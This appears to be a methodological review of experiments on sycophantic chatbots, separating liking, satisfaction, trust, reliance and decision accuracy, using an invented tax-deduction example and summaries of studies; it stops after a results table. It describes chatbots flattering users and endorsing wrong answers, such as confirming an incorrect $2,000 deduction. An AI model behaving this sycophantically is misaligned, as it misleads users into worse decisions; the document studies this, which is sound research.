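# Separating liking, satisfaction, trust and reliance in experiments on sycophantic chatbots

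## What liking, satisfaction, trust and reliance mean when a chatbot agrees

In research on chatbots, sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user whether or not this is warranted. Researchers study its effects on people largely through experiments that assign some participants to an agreeable chatbot and others to a less agreeable one, then compare what the two groups report and do. The comparison often relies on questionnaires about how much participants liked the conversation, how well it served them and how far they trust the chatbot. But researchers usually worry that people will rely on a chatbot that flatters them and make worse decisions as a result. Liking, trust, reliance and good decisions may well be correlated, but they don't have to be, so measuring one of them can easily mislead researchers about the others.

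### Sycophancy, agreement and praise

Published definitions of sycophancy overlap but differ. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint; revised version in *Science*, 2026) describes it as excessive agreement, flattery or validation, including when the chatbot contradicts what the user literally said. For example, a user may write that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot may reassure her that she didn't. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) is stricter. It counts affirmation as sycophantic only if the chatbot compromises its independent judgment or omits a needed correction to give it. The reply need not contain a factual error, but warmth, politeness or genuine agreement alone is not enough.

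A single reply is often not enough to tell whether a chatbot is sycophantic. When a chatbot correctly tells a user she is right, it may have evaluated her claim, or it may have been going to agree whatever she said. So it makes sense to define sycophancy as a tendency across many replies.

Agreement, which means endorsing the user's stated answer, opinion or action, is also different from praise, which is a complimentary tone toward the user. A model can do either without the other (*Sycophantic Praise*, 2026), and people seem to perceive them separately. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants across three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three related clusters: uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and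 excitement ("Was enthusiastic about the conversation"). Excitement was associated with favorable impressions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Whether people like a sycophantic chatbot therefore depends on which part of sycophancy it displays.

### One tax question, measured eight ways

Ines, an invented user, is a freelance translator who bought a $2,000 laptop and uses it for work 60% of the time. She believes she can deduct the full price from her taxable income, but under the rule that applies to her she can deduct only the work share, $1,200. Before she opens the chatbot, a researcher records her initial answer ($2,000), her confidence in it (70%) and her plan to ask an accountant. The chatbot tells her that $2,000 is correct and compliments her on keeping careful records. Ines enters $2,000 on her tax return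 and never contacts the accountant.

A researcher could record at least eight outcomes from this conversation. The numbers and some of the survey items are made up, but other items are based on existing ones. For instance, Rehani and colleagues asked participants how enjoyable talking with the chatbot would be and whether they agreed with the statement "I can trust B", where B is the chatbot.

| Outcome | What it means | Sample item or observation | Ines |
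|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | A positive feeling toward the chatbot or the conversation | "How enjoyable was this conversation?" (1–7) | 6 |
| Satisfaction | Her judgment that the conversation met her needs | "I got what I needed" (1–7) | 7 |
| Approval rating | A vote given to a response | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
| Reported trust | A questionnaire answer about how far she can depend on the chatbot | "I can trust the chatbot" (1–5) | 3 |
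| Perceived reliability | Her numerical estimate of how often the chatbot is right | "Of 100 questions like this, how many would it answer correctly?" | 75 |
| Reliance | Acting on the chatbot's advice, observed in behavior | The amount she enters after the advice | $2,000, as advised and as she had planned |
| Influence | A change in beliefs, confidence, intentions or choices that the conversation caused | Confidence and plans, before and after | Confidence up from 70% to 90%; accountant dropped |
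| Decision accuracy | Whether her final decision is correct | Her entry against the tax rule | Wrong by $800 |

Judged by liking, satisfaction and the thumbs-up, the conversation went very well. Her reported trust is middling. Her tax return is wrong.

Suppose instead that the chatbot had curtly told Ines that the answer is $1,200. She might enjoy this conversation less, rate it 3 for liking, leave no thumbs-up, and still change her entry to $1,200, the correct amount. Liking would be lower than before, but the evidence that she relied on the chatbot would be stronger, because she would have done something she hadn't planned to do.

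The rows for influence and reliance need some care. A rise in Ines's confidence from 70% to 90% shows influence only if her confidence would otherwise have stayed at 70%. Nobody can observe that for a single person, so experimenters compare groups. Reliance is even harder to show, because Ines's entry matches both the advice and what she already believed.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers handle cases like hers. Starting from 729 search results, they selected 22 peer-reviewed experiments on AI-assisted decisions that measured with objective metrics whether people relied on AI advice appropriately, meaning that they followed it when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They found three ways of scoring the same behavior:

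- Ten studies use what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and its correctness. A wrong initial answer, wrong advice and a wrong final answer add up to overreliance.
- Another ten use the appropriateness view, which considers only cases where the person and the AI at first differ in correctness. Ines's case gets no score at all, because her answer and the advice were wrong together.
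- Two use the dominance view, which asks whether the technology pushes people toward better or worse decisions. Her case counts as "detrimental reliance".

The disagreement matters more for sycophancy than for most topics in this literature, because a chatbot that endorses whatever the user already thinks will produce mostly cases like Ines's. In these cases, a researcher using the traditional view records a great deal of overreliance, while one using the appropriateness view has nothing to record. Overreliance, in its plain sense, is acting on wrong advice, but Ines's tax entry can't show whether she acted because of the advice or merely in line with it. A researcher who knows her initial answer can at least see this ambiguity, and 20 of the 22 studies collected an initial answer before showing the advice.

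The reviewed experiments also apply only partly to chatbots. Most had fixed right answers and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. The review notes that open-ended chatbot output, which often has no fixed right answer, may need other metrics. Decision accuracy is limited in the same way, because it is much harder to define for a quarrel between friends than for a tax deduction.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

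*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that drew on research into autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, Lee and See argue that beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behavior if circumstances permit. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

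People tend to rely on automation they trust. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a time-series model of changing trust accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. Raees and Papangelis apply the same distinction to AI advice, treating trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behavior. They also warn, in a point directly relevant to sycophancy, that a person may place high trust in a system that "aligns with them" without having assessed its advice.

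People can rely on a chatbot they don't trust when checking its advice costs too much. A warier Ines might put the chance that the chatbot is wrong at 40%. If she overstates her deduction by $800 and pays tax at 25%, then, leaving penalties aside, the mistake costs her $200 and her expected loss is 0.4 × $200 = $80. An hour with the accountant costs $150. She might reasonably rate her trust in the chatbot at 2 out of 5 and still file the return as it advised. If enough money were at stake, she would go to the accountant instead, even though her trust in the chatbot was the same.

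People can rely heavily on a chatbot they don't trust because it is convenient or spares them embarrassment. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who doubted AI systems' accuracy but used them heavily because they were always available and nobody would judge the question. The same students trusted human teaching assistants but avoided asking them. Eight interviews are thin evidence, and the students' reliance was self-reported rather than observed.

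Researchers shouldn't infer trust from behavior. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, and proceeded without visible objection in the rest. Biswas and Lin state that these labels describe visible acts, not private trust. A user who carried on may have believed the answer, not cared enough to ask, or looked it up elsewhere.

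People can also trust a chatbot without relying on it when they are already confident in their own ability. Someone who has filed freelance tax returns for twenty years may think the chatbot is excellent and still ignore it. Lee and See treat self-confidence as a particularly important influence on reliance, separate from trust, and report an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that performed exactly as well as they did. They also cite a study in which people's self-reports suggested that they preferred automated aids to human ones, although they were more likely to leave the automated aids unused.

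Self-confidence makes reliance especially hard to predict when a chatbot is agreeable. When a chatbot endorses Ines's answer, her trust in it may rise, and so may her confidence in her own knowledge of tax. Greater trust should make her more willing to follow its advice next time, but greater self-confidence should make her less willing to ask for advice or to follow advice that contradicts her. Researchers have to test which effect is larger, and they can't do that with a trust score alone.

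### Calibration

Whether trust is a good thing depends on what the chatbot can do. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the chatbot actually is. Lee and See speak of overtrust when trust exceeds a system's capabilities and of distrust when it falls short of them. Higher trust is therefore not an error in itself. Suppose that users of an ordinary chatbot estimate that it answers 60 of 100 tax questions correctly, and that users of a more agreeable version estimate 75. There are at least three ways this could turn out:

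- The ordinary chatbot gets 60 right and the agreeable one gets 75. Trust is higher, reliability rose with it, and both groups are well calibrated.
- Both chatbots get 60 right. Users of the agreeable version now overtrust it by 15 points.
- Both chatbots get 75 right. Users of the ordinary version were too distrustful, and the agreeable version happens to have brought its users' estimates into line.

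The increase in trust was a mistake only in the second case. In the third, the chatbots were also equally reliable, but trust had started too low. If an experimenter reports a 15-point difference in trust but not how accurate each chatbot was, any of the three cases is possible. Similarly, one wrong answer about a laptop can't show that Ines's estimate of 75 is mistaken, because she was estimating a rate over many questions.

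A chatbot that always endorses the user's answer is exactly as accurate as the user. If Ines is right about 80 of 100 tax questions, so is the chatbot, and if she estimates its reliability at 80%, she is perfectly calibrated on average. But the chatbot is wrong on exactly the 20 questions where she needed help, and she doesn't know when to trust it. An average calibration score can therefore be good even when trust is no guide to whether an individual answer is right. Lee and See have a related concept, resolution, which describes how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

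### The step from approval to reliance

These distinctions matter because researchers often measure approval or reported trust, find it higher for the sycophantic chatbot, and conclude something about reliance or the quality of decisions. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues is a clear example, partly because the rest of the work is careful. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants who got the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, reported 8% more trust in its performance and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "increases users' trust and reliance on AI".

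The questionnaire supports the claim about trust, but the experiment has no behavioral measure of reliance. Participants had no later chance to return to the chatbot, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone acted on what it had told them. A stated likelihood of returning is an intention, which in Lee and See's chain comes before behavior and does not guarantee it. The claim about reliance is therefore a prediction that may turn out to be true.

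The same experiment has more direct evidence of influence, which doesn't require inferring reliance from trust. Participants in the sycophantic condition rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. These results don't show whether the participants' judgment was worse, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and had no independent verdict on who was at fault.

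To show that a high rating leads to a worse decision, a researcher would need to show that people who approve of or trust the chatbot more also act on its advice more, that they do so when the advice is wrong, and that they would have decided better without it. Ines had already settled on $2,000, so in her case the chatbot's endorsement did harm only if the accountant would have caught the mistake. A researcher who collected her trust score and her thumbs-up but never asked about her plans would not know about the accountant.

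## Choosing what the chatbots do differently and what to compare them with

The chatbot that misled Ines agreed with her figure of $2,000, complimented her record-keeping, gave her a wrong answer and left out the rule that might have made her doubt it. The curt chatbot that told her $1,200 differed in all four ways. If Ines likes or trusts one of them more, a researcher can't tell which difference caused this. So before choosing a questionnaire, an experimenter has to decide which difference the study is about and keep the others as constant as possible.

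### Agreement, praise, accuracy and counterargument

Praise is the easiest of the four behaviors to isolate. Both chatbots tell Ines the answer is $1,200, and one adds that she keeps careful records. She may enjoy that conversation more, or she may find the compliment fake and trust the answer less.

Agreement is harder to separate from accuracy, because a chatbot that endorses a wrong figure is also wrong. Experimenters can avoid this by asking about a choice where either option is defensible, such as whether Ines should do her own bookkeeping or pay someone. One chatbot endorses the option she prefers, and the other endorses the alternative. If she rates the one that agreed with her higher, accuracy can't be the reason.

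Accuracy can also raise ratings independently of flattery. If Ines is right more often than a chatbot that ignores her opinion, then a chatbot that always agrees with her is also more accurate than that chatbot, and she would be correct to trust it more.

The last difference is whether the chatbot gives counterarguments. Two chatbots might both conclude that Ines should do her own bookkeeping, while only one lists reasons against it. She may prefer the one-sided reply because it is shorter and clearer, or trust the two-sided reply more because it looks thorough.

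A general instruction to be sycophantic tends to change several of these together. Rehani and colleagues showed people conversations with a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. In their second study, readers rated the flattering version about 1.8 points higher on uncritical agreement, 1.7 points higher on obsequiousness and 0.4 points higher on excitement, all on five-point scales. Trust rose with perceived excitement (r = 0.24), fell with perceived obsequiousness (r = −0.26) and had almost no relation to perceived agreement (r = −0.01). These correlations don't establish what caused the trust, but they suggest that average trust could stay flat because excitement raises it while obsequiousness lowers it.

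Agreement and praise also seem to be separate behaviors inside language models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly when asked neutrally. They varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise. They defined each behavior's direction as the difference between the model's average internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) with and without that behavior. The cosine similarity between the praise direction and each agreement direction stayed below 0.2, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The directions for agreement with correct claims and agreement with incorrect ones were nearly identical in the model's early layers (0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07).

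Vennemeyer and colleagues then added these directions to the activations while the model was answering. Strengthening the praise direction made the model praise more but hardly changed how often it agreed. Strengthening the direction for agreement with false claims hardly changed how often it praised. A chatbot can therefore be built to flatter users without giving in to them, or the reverse. These results don't establish whether an ordinary written instruction would separate the two behaviors as cleanly, or how users would react.

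### Sun and Wang's experiment on stance and demeanor

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and praise separately to test users' reactions. They randomly assigned 224 people to chat online about driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot had instructions to begin with a balanced overview. The two "adaptive" chatbots then supported whichever side the participant took, while the two "consistent" ones kept presenting both sides. One chatbot of each type was complimentary, and the other was neutral, with instructions to avoid praise and even phrases like "thank you". Participants rated their attitude to driverless cars before and after the conversation, and rated the chatbot afterwards on seven-point scales.

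The clearest result concerns perceived authenticity, which Sun and Wang measured with reversed items such as "The chatbot's messages seemed insincere". The average scores were:

| | Complimentary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Consistent | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Participants rated the chatbot that adapted to their views as less authentic than the consistent one when both were complimentary, but more authentic when both were neutral (interaction p = .033). Sun and Wang would probably have missed this interaction if they had varied only stance, because the adaptive and consistent chatbots averaged 3.82 and 3.87 overall. The evidence for each difference on its own is weaker. By their reported standard errors, the gap of 0.48 in the complimentary column is about 1.7 standard errors and the gap of 0.38 in the neutral column is about 1.3. Neither would usually count as significant,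 although Sun and Wang describe the first as significant. The written comments fit the pattern, as twenty-six participants who had talked with the adaptive, complimentary chatbot expressed skepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man".

Sun and Wang also measured cognitive trust (whether the chatbot seemed reliable and expert), affective trust (feelings of care and attachment) and intention to keep using the chatbot. They don't report the average trust score for each of the four chatbots. They report indirect effects, which estimate how much of a difference in trust runs through some third rating:

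| Route to trust | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stance, through less annoyance and resistance | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| Complimentary demeanor, through a stronger sense of human contact | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Adaptive stance combined with compliments, through authenticity | −0.16 | −0.14 | −0.12 |

Only the −0.01 estimate has a confidence interval that includes zero. The first two routes raise trust and the third lowers it, so we can't tell from the table which chatbot people trusted most. Sun and Wang conclude that complimentary chatbots lost trust by adapting, but they found only an indirect loss, through how authentic the chatbot seemed. They also didn't randomly assign authenticity, so some participants may have called the chatbot authentic because they already trusted it.

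The design also doesn't fully separate the two factors. The complimentary chatbots had instructions to use phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement as much as praise. The adaptive chatbots both agreed and dropped counterarguments. They also visibly changed position after a balanced opening, which may look less sincere than agreeing from the start. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral style may have mixed neutrality with formality.

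The experiment could not test reliance because participants had no question with a right answer, no advice to follow and no later chance to choose the chatbot again. Sun and Wang suggest that neutral, adaptive chatbots could lead users to trust a model more than its abilities justify, but they had no measure of the chatbots' accuracy to check this against. Attitudes to driverless cars didn't change significantly. Among participants who started with a positive or negative attitude, 72.9% kept it or moved further in the same direction after talking with the neutral, adaptive chatbot, compared with 57.1% for the neutral, consistent one. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory.

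Tone may affect how authentic a chatbot seems much more than it affects other outcomes. Cheng and colleagues also varied response style in the version of their work published in *Science*, and The Decoder reports that a neutral, machine-like tone didn't change sycophancy's effect on people in conflicts. Experimenters can't assume that what makes a chatbot seem sincere will also change outcomes such as whether users apologize to a friend.

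### What each comparison condition can answer

Sun and Wang compared their adaptive chatbots with balanced ones. Other experimenters have used different comparisons, and the choice determines what a difference between groups means.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Does talking to this chatbot change the outcome at all? | Participants have no chatbot to rate |
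| Default chatbot | What would happen if a company made its product more agreeable? | The default may already be sycophantic |
| Neutral chatbot | What does active validation add? | Models tend to validate users unless something stops them |
| Critical chatbot | How different are the effects of validation and criticism? | Either one could have produced the difference |

The last row causes the most trouble because the gap between a sycophantic and a critical chatbot combines the gap between sycophantic and neutral with the gap between neutral and critical. If average trust is 5.5 for the sycophantic chatbot, 5.3 for the neutral one and 4.3 for the critical one, the total gap is 1.2 points, but validation accounts for only 0.2. Without the neutral group, an experimenter couldn't tell how much of the 1.2 came from validation.

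*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and a group with no AI, in a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. The result for the neutral group makes it more likely that being challenged made people less sure, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that validation had no effect. With the challenging chatbot as the only comparison, it would have been natural to conclude that sycophancy makes people surer of themselves. Other differences remained when the comparison was with the neutral chatbot. For example, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their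 real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and it had no neutral group. Participants who talked with the sycophantic chatbot may have felt more in the right mainly because the others had just been told that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues also found that commercial models endorse users' actions about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did, so the critical chatbot is the one that differs from what people already use.

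If the default chatbot is already agreeable, comparing a sycophantic chatbot with it can hide a real effect. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. When new examples came from a preset list that ignored the participant's current guess, 29.5% found the rule. When the chatbot was instructed to offer examples that fit the guess, 8.4% did, and with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% did. Someone comparing only the last two groups would conclude that confirming people's guesses does no harm.

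A default chatbot can still be useful as a third group. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants talked with an unprompted chatbot, one that validated their beliefs or one that disagreed with them. Using the unprompted chatbot as a baseline lets researchers estimate the effects of validation and disagreement separately, but if that chatbot already tends to side with users, validation's effect will look too small and disagreement's too large.

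A neutral chatbot avoids that problem but takes work to build. Ibrahim and colleagues first had a model reply without instructions about which side to take, then used a second model call to remove the remaining validating language. Their neutral chatbot offered several perspectives and neither agreed nor disagreed. That makes sense for personal dilemmas but not for Ines's tax question, where a chatbot that refuses to say whether $2,000 is correct is unhelpful. For questions with right answers, a better neutral condition is a chatbot that gives the same answer whatever the user has said, confirming Ines's figure if it is right and correcting it if it is wrong.

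A group without a chatbot shows whether people would have been better off deciding alone, as Ines might have been with her accountant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for instance, the control group went straight to the final decision. But people who chat also spend extra minutes thinking about the problem, so a difference between the groups may not be due to anything the chatbot wrote. If the question is specifically about sycophancy, this group works best alongside one that uses a neutral chatbot.

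### Checking that the chatbots differed as intended

A chatbot instructed to flatter users may not do so, or its behavior may change in other ways too. Researchers test for both problems with manipulation checks. In a study of sycophancy, these should cover ratings of how much the chatbot agrees with and praises users, as well as its accuracy and general ability.

Participants or independent readers should rate agreement and praise separately. If the experiment is about praise, only the praise ratings should differ between the groups. Sun and Wang report that each manipulation changed the rating it was meant to change, but they don't report whether it also changed the other one. The changes were also small. Participants rated the adaptive chatbots 4.58 and the consistent ones 4.01 on whether the chatbot seemed to adjust its views to theirs. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 and the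 neutral ones 4.81 on how complimentary they seemed. Sun and Wang report this second difference as significant (p = .012), but by their own standard errors, 0.16 is only about one standard error of the difference. One of the figures may be a misprint. If it isn't, many participants barely noticed the compliments, and the effects of demeanor are difficult to interpret.

Asking participants whether a chatbot flattered them can make them suspicious of it, so these questions should come after the main outcomes are measured. Ibrahim and colleagues asked theirs at the end of the three weeks. They also tested the chatbots on benchmarks before the study and had a language model judge a sample of the participants' conversations.

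Language-model judges are cheap, but they may be bad at detecting that one feature changed much less than another. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, human readers rated the sycophantic and challenging chatbots about 0.4 points apart in excitement. Three language models, rating a larger set of the same kind of conversations, put them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart, almost as far apart as in agreement. Researchers who need to show that enthusiasm stayed constant should therefore use human raters.

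Accuracy needs two figures, one for questions where the user's initial answer is right and one for questions where it is wrong. Overall accuracy can conceal almost everything of interest. Suppose users answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 80 right before consulting one of two invented chatbots:

| | Correct when the user is right (80 questions) | Correct when the user is wrong (20 questions) | Overall |
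|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 72 | 14 | 86% |
| Sycophantic chatbot | 80 | 4 | 84% |

The two chatbots look almost equally good overall, but the neutral one corrects 70% of users' mistakes and the sycophantic one 20%. The sycophantic chatbot does better when users are already right, because it never talks them out of a correct answer. If users later turn out to trust the sycophantic chatbot more, researchers will need both columns to judge whether that trust is justified.

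The remaining check is whether the chatbots have similar general ability. An instruction that is too strong could make a model worse at everything, and people might then react to muddled explanations rather than to sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four chatbot personas and reports roughly the pattern an experimenter should hope for. The more sycophantic personas were less accurate under pressure from a user but had similar general knowledge.

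### System prompts and scripted replies

Most of these experiments used system prompts, which are standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and let the model write its own replies. Participants can then talk about their own lives, and the flattery can refer to what they said. But no two participants get the same treatment, and the chatbot may not follow its instructions. In one of Sun and Wang's sample conversations, a participant calls self-driving cars too dangerous, and the adaptive chatbot, which was told to avoid counterarguments, answers partly by describing the cars' promising safety records. Conversations also differ in length, and companies update or retire models, so another team may not be able to repeat the study exactly.

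A researcher who scripts the replies in advance knows exactly how they differ and how accurate each one is. For example, two groups can read the same correct explanation of the $1,200 deduction, with one sentence of praise added for one group. But scripts work only when the researcher can predict what participants will say, so they suit a tax question much better than a quarrel with a friend. Scripted praise is also generic, and people may see through it more easily than through a compliment about something they just wrote.

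System prompts are the better choice for estimating what a real, agreeable product does to people, since the variation between conversations is part of what users would experience. Scripts are usually better for finding out whether praise or agreement is responsible for an effect. An experiment can also combine the two, as Batista and Griffiths did when they kept a live chatbot but took the number sequences for one group from a fixed list. An experimenter could likewise have a model write one reply to each participant and then edit it, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did for their neutral chatbot, so that one group sees it with a compliment and the other without. Someone would need to check that the edit changed only the compliment and left the advice the same.

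## Measuring liking and satisfaction

Once Ines has finished talking with her chatbot, an experimenter can find out whether she liked it in at least seven ways.

| Instrument | Typical wording | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | How enjoyable was the conversation? | Pleasure in the moment |
| Satisfaction | "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" | Whether she thinks it met her needs |
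| Perceived response quality | How good were the responses? | Her opinion of the content, whether or not she can judge it |
| Feeling understood | Did the chatbot make you feel understood and cared for? | The social side of liking |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of these chatbots would you most like to keep talking to? | A ranking of the options on offer |
| Stated intention to return | How likely are you to use it again for similar questions? | A prediction about her own behavior |
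| Choice with real consequences | Spend more time with it, or leave now? | What she will give up to have it |

These look interchangeable, but in several experiments one of them changed while another stayed where it was.

### Ratings after the conversation

Questionnaires often mix liking with satisfaction. Rehani and colleagues asked readers how satisfying, pleasant, enjoyable and exciting it would be to talk with a chatbot, and averaged the four answers. In a separate set of questions, they asked how useful, valuable or worthwhile the conversation would be. "Satisfying" could belong to either set, so a researcher who wants to measure liking alone should probably leave it out.

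A friendlier chatbot can be more enjoyable without seeming more useful. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it showed personality, simulated emotion and acted invested in the user. Relationship-seeking differs from sycophancy, though both can make a chatbot pleasant. On 0–100 scales, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The advantage in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a single-session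 experiment would have measured it at its largest.

Ratings of response quality are only as good as the user's ability to judge the response, even though they sound more objective than ratings of enjoyment. Ines would rate her chatbot's tax advice highly because she doesn't know the rule. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, both for hypothetical conflicts and for their own, but these ratings show only which advice participants thought was better.

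Questions about feeling understood have a different problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked how far the chatbot had made participants feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. "Validated" and "affirmed" nearly describe what a sycophantic chatbot is instructed to do, so a higher score than a neutral chatbot's on these two items may only show that participants noticed the difference between the chatbots. Reporting the other four items separately would be safer.

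### How a good impression spreads

People who like someone tend to rate that person's other qualities more highly, including ones they know little about. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Ines may enjoy a compliment about her record-keeping, rate the conversation 6 out of 7 for enjoyment, and then give the tax information a 6 as well.

In Rehani and colleagues' second study, readers who rated a chatbot as more excited also rated it higher for enjoyment, usefulness, information quality, getting a task done, potential as a friend and being worth using again (correlations of 0.26 to 0.34). Readers who rated the chatbot as more fawning gave it lower ratings on all six measures (−0.18 to −0.27). Enthusiasm correlated about as strongly with information quality as with potential friendship, which is hard to explain unless a general impression of the chatbot influenced the ratings. But different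 readers saw different conversations, and the fawning replies may have contained worse information.

The halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating, can't explain everything, because sycophancy raises some ratings more than others. In one of the shorter studies in their series on personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. People rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher on recognizing their strengths and 0.54 higher on understanding and care. On practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07 and not significant.

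In the warning-label experiment, all 2,610 participants talked with the same sycophantic chatbot, and some of them saw a warning banner. The most detailed banner warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. This banner lowered perceived response quality by 0.14 standard deviations and the stated likelihood of returning by 0.11, but had no detectable effect on how understood participants felt.

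An experimenter can check for a halo effect by including a rating that the difference between the chatbots shouldn't affect. For example, if two chatbots give identical tax advice and one adds a compliment, participants should rate the advice as equally clear. If they rate the complimentary chatbot's advice as clearer, the compliment has probably raised their other ratings too. It also helps to ask the most important question first, so that answers to other questions can't influence it.

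### Preferences, intentions and choices

Participants who try only one chatbot have to rate it against whatever they remember of others. Having them compare several chatbots side by side avoids this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people exchange three turns with each of three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most want to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

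Which chatbot people choose depends on the alternatives offered. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* also reports that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the alternatives were disagreeable chatbots that challenged their political beliefs, so some people may have been avoiding an argument. The experiments also found that validation made the chatbots enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made people's attitudes more extreme. An enjoyment rating could therefore miss the part of the conversation that changed people's attitudes.

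It is easy to ask people whether they intend to use a chatbot again, but their answers depend on need as well as liking. Ines might like her chatbot but not plan to return soon because she has no more tax questions until next spring. She might also dislike it and still plan to use it on Monday because the accountant is expensive. The usual wording asks about returning "for similar questions", which addresses the first case only if she imagines having such questions.

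People are less likely to make a choice out of politeness to the experimenter if it takes time or effort, but the choice can still be hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, which took extra time, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 against 35.9 on a 0–100 scale), so the choice probably reflects some attachment. But people evidently also say goodbye for reasons other than fondness. Goodbyes were fairly common even among people who had used the coldest version, and overall there was no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

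For most purposes, it would be better to have participants choose whether to use the chatbot again on a task where mistakes cost them money. Even then, a participant could choose to hear the chatbot's opinion again and then ignore it.

### Naveed and Fain's four personas

Naveed and Fain, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared how sycophantic chatbots behave on benchmarks with how users rate them. They gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. The default had no special instructions. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy above agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" persona affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently, while the "hard-sycophantic" one was told never to say the user was wrong.

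To measure accuracy under pressure, the researchers had the model answer factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the personas. Another 198 people wrote two emails each, got feedback from a persona at least twice and revised their drafts. A language model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona had helped.

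| | Objective | Default | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Replies that validated the user | 50.1% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Respect, compared with objective (1–5 scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (1–5 scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
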